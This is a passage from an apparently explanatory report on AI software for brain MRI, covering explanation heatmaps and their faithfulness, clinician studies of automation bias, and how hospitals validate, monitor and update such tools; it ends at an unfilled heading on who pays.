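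Grad-CAM, the most common method, builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network, which holds coarse maps that each respond to a pattern in the scan. The software weights each map by how strongly the network's score depends on it, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to fit the scan. If the layer divides a head 200 millimetres long into ten cells, each cell is 20 millimetres long, about half the length of a hippocampus. Many networks also merge the different types of MRI image in their first layer. Grad-CAM then gives one heatmap for all of them, so it can't show whether the network relied on, for example, the contrast-enhanced image.

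Occlusion is easier to understand. The software covers one block of the scan and runs the classifier again. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.50, that block gets a value of 0.30, and the software moves on to the next block. In tests by Jin and colleagues, occlusion took about 16 minutes per scan, while Grad-CAM took less than a second.

Reports like Quantib ND's compare the volume of each brain region, measured from the software's outline, with volumes in healthy people. Suppose a patient's hippocampus takes up 0.20% of the space inside the skull, a ratio that adjusts for head size, and healthy people of the same age and sex average 0.24%, with a standard deviation of 0.02%. That is two standard deviations below average, at about the 2nd percentile. Against another company's reference group, with an average of 0.23% and a standard deviation of 0.025%, the same hippocampus would be at about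 the 12th percentile.

A doctor can check this kind of explanation by looking at the outline. But the explanation describes the patient's brain, and it explains a classifier's answer only if the classifier uses those volumes. If the classifier is a linear model, like the one behind neuropacs, the software can also report each region's exact contribution to the answer. Even then, neighbouring regions tend to deteriorate together, so the model may give a large weight to one and almost none to another for no medical reason.

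An example-based explanation shows the doctor stored scans that the software has matched to the new patient's, along with their confirmed diagnoses. To find them, the network turns each scan into a list of several hundred numbers, and the software picks the stored scans whose lists are closest to the new patient's. The doctor can then judge whether the scans really look alike. Two lists may be close because the scans came from the same scanner, which is a form of shortcut learning. Another version, the counterfactual, alters the patient's own scan just enough to change the network's answer. For an Alzheimer's classifier, it might show the same brain with a larger hippocampus.

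### Are the maps faithful and stable?

A faithful map marks what the classifier actually used. Many researchers test whether the map matches what a doctor would look at, which is easier. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a typical example, measured how far the maps overlapped with tumour outlines and asked three radiologists to rate the explanations on a five-point scale. A map that covers the tumour will do well on both measures, even if the classifier got its answer from something else. When Duong and colleagues painted over the tumours, the classifiers they tested still named most tumour types correctly.

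The best test on brain MRI is by Jin and colleagues, who compared 16 methods of making explanation maps for classifiers that separate low-grade from high-grade gliomas. To know what a faithful map should show, they generated artificial scans in which the tumour's shape always matched the grade on the contrast-enhanced image but matched it only 70% of the time on another type of image, FLAIR. They then checked which image the classifier had learned to use. It was correct 99% of the time when only the shape on the contrast-enhanced image matched the grade, and never when only the shape on FLAIR did.

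A faithful map should therefore concentrate on the tumour in the contrast image. The researchers scored each method by what share of its map's weight on that image fell inside the tumour.

| Method | Share of the weight inside the tumour |
| --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation (best of the 16) | 0.49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 |

Fourteen of the 16 methods scored 0.23 or less. These scores may be slightly too low, since a network that judges shape could be using the edge just outside the tumour. A second test, on real scans, deleted the most highlighted parts first and measured whether accuracy fell faster than with random deletion. On a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is the maximum, the best method scored 0.37. SmoothGrad did comparatively well on this test, at 0.29.

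The maps were also poor at warning of errors. For 12 of the 16 methods, how closely the maps matched the tumour differed significantly between the classifier's right and wrong answers. But the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from a single map whether the answer was right. Six neurosurgeons who rated the maps agreed no more than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.02). They tended to assume that the map showed how the classifier had actually reasoned, so they accepted or rejected its answer based on whether the map looked sensible.

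An explanation map is stable if unimportant changes barely affect it. Fabian Eitel and Kerstin Ritter tested this in 2019 by training the same Alzheimer's network repeatedly, with identical settings, on structural MRI. Some widely used mapping methods gave very inconsistent maps for the same person across the trained networks. A company that retrains its software could therefore change its explanations without changing its accuracy. Cao and colleagues want developers to test whether maps remain stable after small changes to the model and the scan.

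Zahran and colleagues point out that a map can show which regions influenced a prediction but does not prove that the prediction is correct or fair. Even a faithful, stable map that highlights the hippocampus on an Alzheimer's scan doesn't show whether the network responded to that region's size, its brightness or a blurred edge.

### What happened when neurosurgeons saw the maps

The neurosurgeon study by Jin and colleagues is the most direct test on brain MRI. Thirty-five Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, were each asked to read the same 25 glioma scans online and decide whether the tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, they gave an answer, could change it after seeing the classifier's answer, and could change it again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The classifier was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

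The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the classifier's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw the map. The gain from the classifier's answer was statistically significant, but the further gain from the map was not. The classifier alone scored 88.0%, so the neurosurgeons roughly matched it when they had its help.

| Neurosurgeon's decision | Correct when the classifier was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the classifier was wrong (89 decisions) |
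| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| After seeing its answer | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| After seeing the map | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The classifier's answer corrected 36 decisions and made eight correct ones wrong. Adding the map changed only 13 more, improving nine and worsening four. Among the 89 decisions where a warning would have been valuable, the map produced a net gain of one.

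The neurosurgeons rated the map for one correct prediction 3.1 out of 10 for agreement with their own judgement, and the map for a wrong prediction 6.7. However, the researchers raised a doubt about the reference label of the second scan. In interviews and comments, participants said the maps lacked explicit reasons and descriptions of clinical features.

The design may understate what maps can do, because each neurosurgeon had already committed to an answer twice before seeing the map. The participants also did not have the patient's history or symptoms. Even so, a map that exposed the classifier's errors should have changed more than a few of those 89 decisions.

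### Experiments on other kinds of scan

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomised 226 to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. This matters because one of the main reasons for providing explanations is to expose a model that relies on the wrong evidence.

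The type of explanation can affect how accurately doctors diagnose with AI advice. In a randomised experiment published in 2024, 220 US doctors each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. When the advice was right, the doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all eight cases, that averages about 75% with boxes and 70% with examples, though the advantage of boxes would have shrunk if the advice had been wrong far more often.

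The doctors also agreed with the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether or not the advice was right. Boxes seem to have worked better because they made doctors more willing to follow advice, which helps only when the tool is accurate, as in the worked example. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand, so the result shows how doctors react to good explanations, not how well software produces them.

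*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) found that maps helped radiologists look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw maps explaining the AI's advice reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who had the same kind of advice without explanations (confidence interval for the gain, 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. A map shows where a lesion is, which is most of what a radiologist needs to spot one, but it does not describe what the tissue looks like, which also matters when grading a glioma.

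*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that radiography readers became less accurate when they saw only a heatmap, then improved when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

Language models offer explanations in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. Twenty of the radiologists listed neuroradiology among their specialties. The study randomly assigned participants to work without help or with advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats.

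| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no help | Followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

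Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists find the model's errors, but the evidence for this is weaker than the overall result suggests. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, and the model was also right more often when it reasoned in steps. Among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, though this restriction removed many informative cases.

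The result for the list of five diagnoses is more surprising, because doctors are taught to consider alternatives. A list that comes with reasons may give the impression that this has already been done.

### Automation bias

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the tool's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

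| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experienced radiologists were misled less often but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures show that early accuracy can lead radiologists to keep trusting a tool after it becomes less accurate, which matters when a change of scanner lowers a tool's accuracy. They don't measure how often automation bias does harm in a clinic, because a tool would rarely be wrong on 30% of cases straight after a perfect start.

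*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023) describes a similar mammography experiment with 92 radiologists. They were right 78% of the time when the AI suggestion was right and wrong 72% of the time when it was wrong. Errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups, including those who saw heatmaps. The radiologists did look at the heatmaps, often before reading the suggestion.

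According to *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), explanations made users think for longer when they disagreed with a model, which could reduce over-reliance. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer seem rigorous, and a tired doctor may find it easier to accept a reason than to test it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports concern that doctors rely too heavily on opaque software when they are short of time or overloaded. The experiments above mostly took place online, without the pressure of waiting scans, so they may underestimate over-reliance.

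Doctors can also trust software too little. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) describes algorithm aversion, in which people tolerate fewer errors from software than from a human colleague and lose trust quickly after seeing one. The two Oslo neuroradiologists who did worse with NeuroQuant's report than NeuroQuant did alone may be an example. A hospital could see both problems with the same tool if trainees accept all its output and a senior colleague who once saw it make a mistake ignores it.

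Even when the neurosurgeons gave their own answers first, they sometimes moved towards the classifier's mistakes, though in only eight of 759 decisions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe another approach, a protocol that shows evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a study of only ten clinicians, it improved accuracy and helped them match their trust to the tool's performance.

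### How strong the evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical imaging software. Eight were about the brain. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. The table gives results for the studies that measured each outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Found a benefit |
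| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Clinicians trusted the tool more | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnoses or decisions improved | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Clinicians were safer against wrong answers | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The 68% overstates what explanations add. The 23 studies include the one with neurosurgeons because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came from the classifier's answer, and Ud Din and colleagues themselves note that the map added nothing significant. The bottom row comes closest to showing whether clinicians trust the output rightly, and only six studies addressed it.

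The reviewers consider example-based and concept-based explanations more promising than heatmaps. Concept-based explanations describe the scan in medical terms, such as "irregular border". For prostate MRI, radiologists in one study rated heatmaps poorly, while another group found an interactive concept-based tool helpful. This fits the neurosurgeons' complaint about missing clinical descriptions. The support for examples is weaker than it appears, because the largest and most rigorous study, with 118 participants, recruited people without medical expertise. In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 doctors, examples were less helpful than boxes when the advice was right.

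Explanations may matter less in real use than people hope. The review includes a deployment in which 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses.

### Explanation or validation?

Some researchers conclude that doctors should rely on validation instead of explanations of individual results. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that a heatmap leaves the doctor to guess what the model found in the highlighted area, and that people tend to guess whatever they would have looked for themselves. They thought the explanation methods available then could help developers find faults and audit a system, but could not justify a decision about one patient. They recommended thorough internal and external validation instead.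 Doctors already prescribe some drugs on a similar basis, when trials have shown that they work but their mechanisms are poorly understood.

Defenders of explanations reply that validation measures average performance, but a doctor's patient may be unlike anyone in the test. Validation also can't settle a disagreement between the clinician and the AI. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) cites two studies in which explanations mattered most when the AI's answer differed from the clinician's. The neurosurgeons were also more likely to want a map when the classifier had contradicted them.

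The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a different objection to heatmaps in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, researchers should build models that people can follow from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The multiple sclerosis model that uses vein signs, rim lesions and cortical lesions comes close to this. A neurologist who disagrees with its answer can check the scan for the vein. A simple model will be less accurate than a network that learns from raw scans if the network detects something the simple model misses. For Alzheimer's disease, the difference may be modest, because credible classifiers reach only about 80–85% accuracy and much of the signal is shrinkage that software can already measure.

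The evidence on heatmaps favours Ghassemi and colleagues. The maps tested on brain tumours were mostly unfaithful to the model, and they barely helped neurosurgeons catch errors. But validation alone isn't enough. The 80% accurate tool in the worked example could do very well in a validation study and still be right on only 60% of scans at a hospital with a different scanner, and doctors there would have no sign of this on any given day. A calibrated confidence score or a warning that the scan is unlike the training data would address this more directly than a heatmap, though few of these experiments tested either.

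*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, seems to take a similar view. Its seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool cover topics such as the patients studied, the comparator and the consequences of an error, but not why the tool gave a particular answer.

### Why clinicians accept or refuse these tools

Explanations are popular in surveys of clinicians. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) found that four of seven imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust. One of the studies it covers surveyed 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan, who were more inclined to use AI if they found its results understandable. In another, 70% of pathologists and neuropathologists said explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

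These survey answers measure how appealing clinicians find a system, and some come from very few people. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025) reports a trust score of 100% for a system that combines MRI, clinical data and a memory test, based on a survey of five doctors. One trusted the system fully, while the other four trusted it conditionally and wanted further clarification, so counting only full trust would give 20%.

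The neurosurgeons' answers are more informative because they had just used the software. Their most common reasons for looking at a map were building and adjusting their trust in the AI (18 participants), checking its decisions (16) and doubting a prediction (15). Only one chose legal requirements. Yet 23 of the 35 wanted an explanation for fewer than three scans in ten, and seven wanted one for more than seven in ten. Showing a map on every scan would annoy most of them, but removing maps entirely would frustrate the seven who want them often. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2024), physicians liked being able to switch the heatmap on and off.

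Trust and adoption don't always change together. The neurosurgeons' willingness to use the classifier in routine practice rose from 4.1 to 5.1 out of 10 when they saw its test results, then fell to 4.6 after they had used it, though that drop could be due to chance. Their opinions also varied more after the 25 scans. A quarter rated their willingness at 1 or below and another quarter at 8 or above, although the classifier had made the same three mistakes for all of them.

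## What must a hospital still check before and after it switches a tool on?

Even doctors who weigh a tool's answers carefully need it to be accurate on their own scanners and patients, and no regulator tests that. A hospital has to gather what companies have published and find out the rest itself.

### What a buyer finds

A hospital buying MRI software for dementia diagnosis in 2021 would have found little published clinical validation. *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools* (Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence on 17 products that measure brain volume to support dementia diagnosis. Eleven of the companies had published some technical validation, such as a comparison with hand-drawn outlines, but only four had published a clinical validation in people with dementia. Even a study that only correlated the software's volumes with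 doctors' visual ratings counted as clinical.

The evidence was no better for multiple sclerosis tools. In *Commercial volumetric MRI reporting tools in multiple sclerosis*, Mendelsohn, Pemberton and colleagues (2022) found 10 products. Six had technical validation, and one company had tested its report with the clinicians who would use it. Across radiology, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked products.

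Antonissen and colleagues repeated van Leeuwen's audit with papers up to March 2023. Among the 85 products on both lists, the share without any evidence fell from 61% to 19%. But researchers without ties to the vendor produced 45% of the newer papers, compared with 49% in the first audit, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 16% of the newer studies were prospective.

US buyers can also read the FDA's public summaries, and several reviews have counted what these summaries disclose. *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, covered dementia devices. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covered radiology, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*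 covered every specialty.

| Devices | Share whose FDA summary reported each item |
| --- | --- |
| 24 for dementia (Chen and colleagues) | Training data 42%, validation data 8% |
| 717 in radiology (Sivakumar and colleagues) | Clinical testing 29%, testing with a human user 8%, prospective testing 5% |
| 691 in all specialties (*Benefit-Risk Reporting*) | Type of study 53%, sample size 47%, patients' demographics 4.5% |

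A company may have data that its summary leaves out. Chen and colleagues considered only each device's first clearance, and found validation data in journals for ten of the 24 devices. A buyer can ask the company for any missing data. Trials are much rarer than accuracy studies. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found a registered trial for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices and 6 of 62 neurology devices.

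Some specialists think the evidence is still too limited for hospitals to buy these tools routinely. The *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology* advise against general use of commercial AI tools in multiple sclerosis for now, but do not rule out a hospital trying a particular product.

### Four tools measuring the same patients

Most of this evidence concerns one product at a time, so it does not show whether two products would give a patient the same result. *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry* (Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on the same scans of 47 people with tremor, 38 of whom had Parkinson's disease. All the scans came from one 3-tesla machine in L'Aquila, Italy. The table gives the average volumes in cubic centimetres.

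| Region | icobrain dm | Pixyl | Neurophet AQUA | mdbrain | Consistency (ICC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hippocampi | 9.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.49 |
| Temporal lobes | 140 | 113 | 102 | 129 | 0.55 |
| Frontal lobes | 228 | 166 | 161 | 162 | 0.43 |
| Lateral ventricles (fluid-filled spaces) | 42.7 | 34.1 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 0.92 |
| Whole brain | 1,431 | 1,067 | 1,077 | 1,130 | 0.51 |

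The last column gives the intraclass correlation coefficient. The version used here measures how consistently the tools separate patients with large volumes from those with small ones, ignoring any constant gap between tools. A value of 1 means perfect consistency.

Saltarelli and colleagues conclude that the tools largely preserve the ranking of patients. That is clearly true for the ventricles, which stand out sharply on MRI, but doubtful for the hippocampus, where the figure of 0.49 falls just inside the range they classify as poor. They also report 0.79 for the hippocampus, but that figure is for the average of all four tools, and a hospital normally buys one.

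If a patient moves from a hospital that uses icobrain dm to one that uses mdbrain, a reading of 9.3 cubic centimetres for the two hippocampi will fall to about 7.2 on average, even if nothing in the brain has changed. That apparent loss of 23% equals about six years of disease if the hippocampus shrinks by 4% a year. A patient moving the other way could lose the same amount of tissue and appear stable.

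Fixed cut-offs have the same problem. *Quantitative MRI in Neuroimaging* treats a hippocampus under 3.0 cubic centimetres as a marker of Alzheimer's disease. A hippocampus that measures 3.3 cubic centimetres on icobrain dm would measure about 2.6 on mdbrain if the gap between the two tools were proportional.

Percentiles should differ less between tools, because each company compares patients with its own reference group, measured by its own software. But the reference groups also differ, and the study could not compare percentiles because the tools did not report them consistently.

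Part of the gap may arise because some tools adjust brain volumes for head size and others don't. Three of the tools measured larger brains in men than in women. However, icobrain dm showed no significant difference, and its whole-brain volumes varied much less from patient to patient, as would happen if they were already adjusted. A hospital comparing reports should ask the vendors whether their volumes are adjusted for head size.

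The study cannot show which tool is most accurate, because nobody had measured the patients' brains by another method. It analysed only patients for whom all four tools produced a volume, and its confidence intervals suggest that this was about 25 of the 47 for the whole brain. It also used a single scanner, which removed a source of disagreement that patients who change hospital would face.

The simplest remedy is for the new hospital to obtain the old scan, not just the old report, and run it and the new scan through its own software. This leaves only the difference between scanners, which can still be large. Mendelsohn and colleagues report that Icometrix requires the same scanner and settings for accurate comparisons over time with its multiple sclerosis product. According to the German guidelines, the real change in a patient's brain volume is often smaller than the measurement noise.

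### Checking that the label fits

A hospital can find many problems before it runs the software. For example, the hypothetical classifier that helps neurologists decide whether to order an amyloid test is labeled for people aged 55 or over with memory loss and for a specific type of scan. The hospital can list last year's memory-clinic scans and count how many qualify. If 12% of the patients were under 55, 15% of the scans had the wrong settings, and the two problems were unrelated, the hospital could have used the classifier on only about three-quarters of the scans. It can then change its scanning protocol or accept that each useful result will cost a third more.

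A tool's label can also be broader than the evidence. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* (Kelly, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) lists brain products that companies advertise for children or for all ages, and notes that some of their uses, such as dementia, do not seem relevant to children. A children's hospital should therefore ask how many children the company tested the tool on, even if it is advertised for them.

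### A silent test on past scans

The next step is local acceptance testing, which checks that the tool performs as the hospital expects before staff rely on it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to do this even when a product has the CE mark. The test scans should reflect the hospital's own protocols and patients. The vendor must not have used them in development, so the hospital has to leave out any scans it sold to the vendor.

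To check the classifier, the hospital might take consecutive past patients until it has 50 with a confirmed diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and 50 whose symptoms had another cause. Staff run the software on the scans, keep the results out of the patients' records, and compare them with the diagnoses. The label gives a sensitivity of 90%, so the classifier should miss about five of the 50 Alzheimer's cases. The hospital decides beforehand to investigate if the classifier misses ten or more.

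| True sensitivity at this hospital | Chance that the classifier misses ten or more of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 96% |

A test of this size will almost certainly catch a serious failure, such as a scanner the software cannot handle, and will seldom raise a false alarm. It has only slightly more than a 50% chance of catching a drop to 80%. If the hospital has two scanners, testing 25 patients on each will give even less precise results for each machine, so a large difference between them is a reason to test more scans.

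If the tool performs poorly, the hospital may want a different cut-off. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) recommends adjusting cut-offs where needed, and calibrating the tool locally where the vendor supports it and the law permits. The hospital should choose the new cut-off on one group of patients and check it on another. It should also ask whether the change takes the product outside its authorised use.

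Tests on past scans miss some problems that arise in daily use, such as inconsistent image labels from scanners, network failures, and results that arrive after the doctor has finished. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* therefore proposes running an Alzheimer's classifier on new patients as they arrive while keeping its predictions out of clinical decisions. The proposal is based on general guidance for medical AI because nobody has completed a comparable trial for Alzheimer's disease.

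Hospitals already run silent trials of AI tools for other scans. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the software's output. The team later reviewed the results and used them to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. Because doctors do not see the output, a silent trial puts no patient at risk from automation bias, but it also cannot show how doctors will react to the tool. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends a limited live trial before full deployment, which lets the hospital observe those reactions.

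### When the doctor and the tool disagree

The silent period also shows how often the tool and the doctors will disagree. Suppose they give different answers on 30 of 200 scans, and a specialist who has seen neither answer settles each case. The hospital should also send the specialist some of the other 170 scans, because the doctor and the tool can make the same mistake. If both were wrong on 2 of 20 such scans, there are probably around 17 shared errors among the 170, though a sample of 20 is too small to give a precise estimate.

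The hospital then needs written rules for live use. For this classifier, they might be:

| Situation | What the neurologist does |
| --- | --- |
| The software rejects the scan | Decides without it, and a technologist records the reason |
| The software flags Alzheimer's, but the neurologist does not suspect it | Looks at the scan and history again, and orders the amyloid test if any doubt remains |
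| The software finds no sign of Alzheimer's, but the neurologist suspects it | Orders the test anyway |
| The score is close to the cut-off | Treats it as no result |

These rules let the software add a test but never cancel one. They suit a classifier that misses one case in ten, when a missed patient could lose the chance of early treatment. They would be a poor fit for a tool that measures tumour growth, since a false report of growth could lead doctors to stop a drug that is working.

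Someone must also have the authority to overrule the software. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and issued in May 2026, recommends that users be licensed physicians who could do the same work without the software and can judge whether its output is valid. By that standard, a family doctor who cannot interpret a brain MRI should not use BrainSee, although its usability test included family doctors. The stricter standard is more convincing because a doctor who cannot read the scan has little basis for rejecting a score that the scan does not support.

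The practice parameter also asks each practice to set up a governance group that chooses and tests tools and can withdraw them. The group should include at least one physician who works in diagnostic imaging. Members with an interest in a product, including a doctor who asked for it, should stay out of decisions about it. The group's minutes should record the risks it has accepted and the conditions under which it will switch a tool off. Writing those conditions down early matters because staff who rely on a tool will find reasons to keep it.

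### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passes its acceptance test can still drift, meaning its performance gradually declines, often because its inputs have changed. The hospital can monitor those inputs by recording the scanner, its settings, the patient's age and the share of scans the software rejects. If rejections jump the week after a scanner upgrade, the upgrade is probably the cause.

Outputs are harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital tracks the share of scans that its classifier flags. In its clinic, 60% of patients have Alzheimer's disease, and the classifier starts with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

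| What has happened | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of scans flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| More false alarms after a scanner upgrade | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| More false alarms and more missed cases | 80% | 75% | 58% |
| Family doctors refer more patients without Alzheimer's, so only 40% have it | 90% | 90% | 42% |

With 100 scans a month, the share will vary between about 48% and 68% by chance alone, so a rise to 66% would not stand out in a single month. Over four months the normal range narrows to about 53% to 63%, and the rise becomes visible. The change in the third row would never show up, because the extra false alarms exactly replace the missed cases. In the fourth row the software is working as well as before, even though that row looks like the biggest problem.

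A hospital can tell these cases apart only by the patients' true diagnoses, and how soon it learns them depends on the disease. A pathologist can identify a tumour within days or weeks of surgery. A neurologist can check a doubtful new lesion in multiple sclerosis on the next scan. A tool like BrainSee predicts whether a patient will develop dementia within five years, so a hospital may wait that long to learn that a low score was wrong, and by then the patient may have moved away or died.

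The memory-clinic classifier is in between, since an amyloid test could settle many cases quickly. But neurologists will mostly order the test for patients the software flags, so the cases it misses stay hidden. To find them, the clinic could offer the test to a random sample of patients the software clears and have a specialist review the positive results. If the classifier is working as it did at launch, a sample of 50 should contain about 7 missed cases. Under the conditions in the table's third row, it would contain about 14. The sample would probably reveal a decline that doesn't show in the share of flagged scans.

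A single hospital collects such cases slowly, so a shared registry can help. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry that tracks how algorithms perform in real use. If the same product starts rejecting more scans at twenty hospitals at once, the cause is more likely to be the software than a local scanner. The college also runs ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises hospitals with good AI practices. Its requirements, listed in the college's *Site Attestation Information*, include a documented way for local experts to assess each model on local data.

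According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, ARCH-AI recognises organisations that attest to having these practices. A badge is therefore stronger evidence that a hospital has made a commitment than that it tests its software well. A formal accreditation scheme is in preparation, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the college expects its council to approve it in spring 2027.

### When the vendor changes the software

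A tool's results can change as soon as a new version is installed. In the United States, a company with an FDA-approved change plan can release certain updates without another review, so the hospital may be the first outside body to see their effect. Under the practice parameter, vendors should notify customers before a new version is installed, and are encouraged to note any change in performance for particular groups of patients.

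Hospitals can keep the scans from the acceptance test and run each new version of the tool on them before it goes live. Because the scans are identical, any difference in the answers comes from the software. If 6 of 100 answers change, staff can review those six cases to see whether the new answers are better. Six cases are too few to prove that the new version is more accurate, but they may show, for example, that every changed answer came from one scanner. Because the stored scans never change, this check cannot detect drift caused by new scanners or new patients, so a hospital also needs monitoring.

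Updates matter most for tools that track change over time. If a new version measures every hippocampus 3% smaller, each returning patient will seem to have lost 3% more hippocampal tissue than they have. Saltarelli and colleagues advise using the same version throughout a patient's follow-up, and recalibrating locally when a change is unavoidable. If the hospital still has the earlier scans, it can rerun them on the new version so that the same version measures all the scans it compares. It should also ask for a contract that lets it return to the old version if the test goes badly.

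### What recalls reveal

Companies sometimes recall a product after finding a fault, though for software this often means correcting the product instead of removing it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and 79 recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the early-recall rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved.

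Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A later study is less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled, half of them within 458 days. The raw figures show a similar pattern:

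| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

After adjusting for other device features, though, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information raised the recall rate by only 39%, with a range from 16% lower to 252% higher. Much of the raw difference may come from product type. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but 2.1% of standalone software, which includes most brain MRI tools.

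These low rates are only partly reassuring, because a broken device gets noticed but a classifier that starts to miss a few more cases of Alzheimer's disease may never attract a complaint. Among the recalled devices, the most commonly reported problem was use that the manufacturer did not expect, which hospitals can reduce through training. Hospitals also need to know quickly whether a recall affects them. The practice parameter recommends an up-to-date inventory of every AI tool, with its version and intended use.

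### Who pays for the tool and the checking

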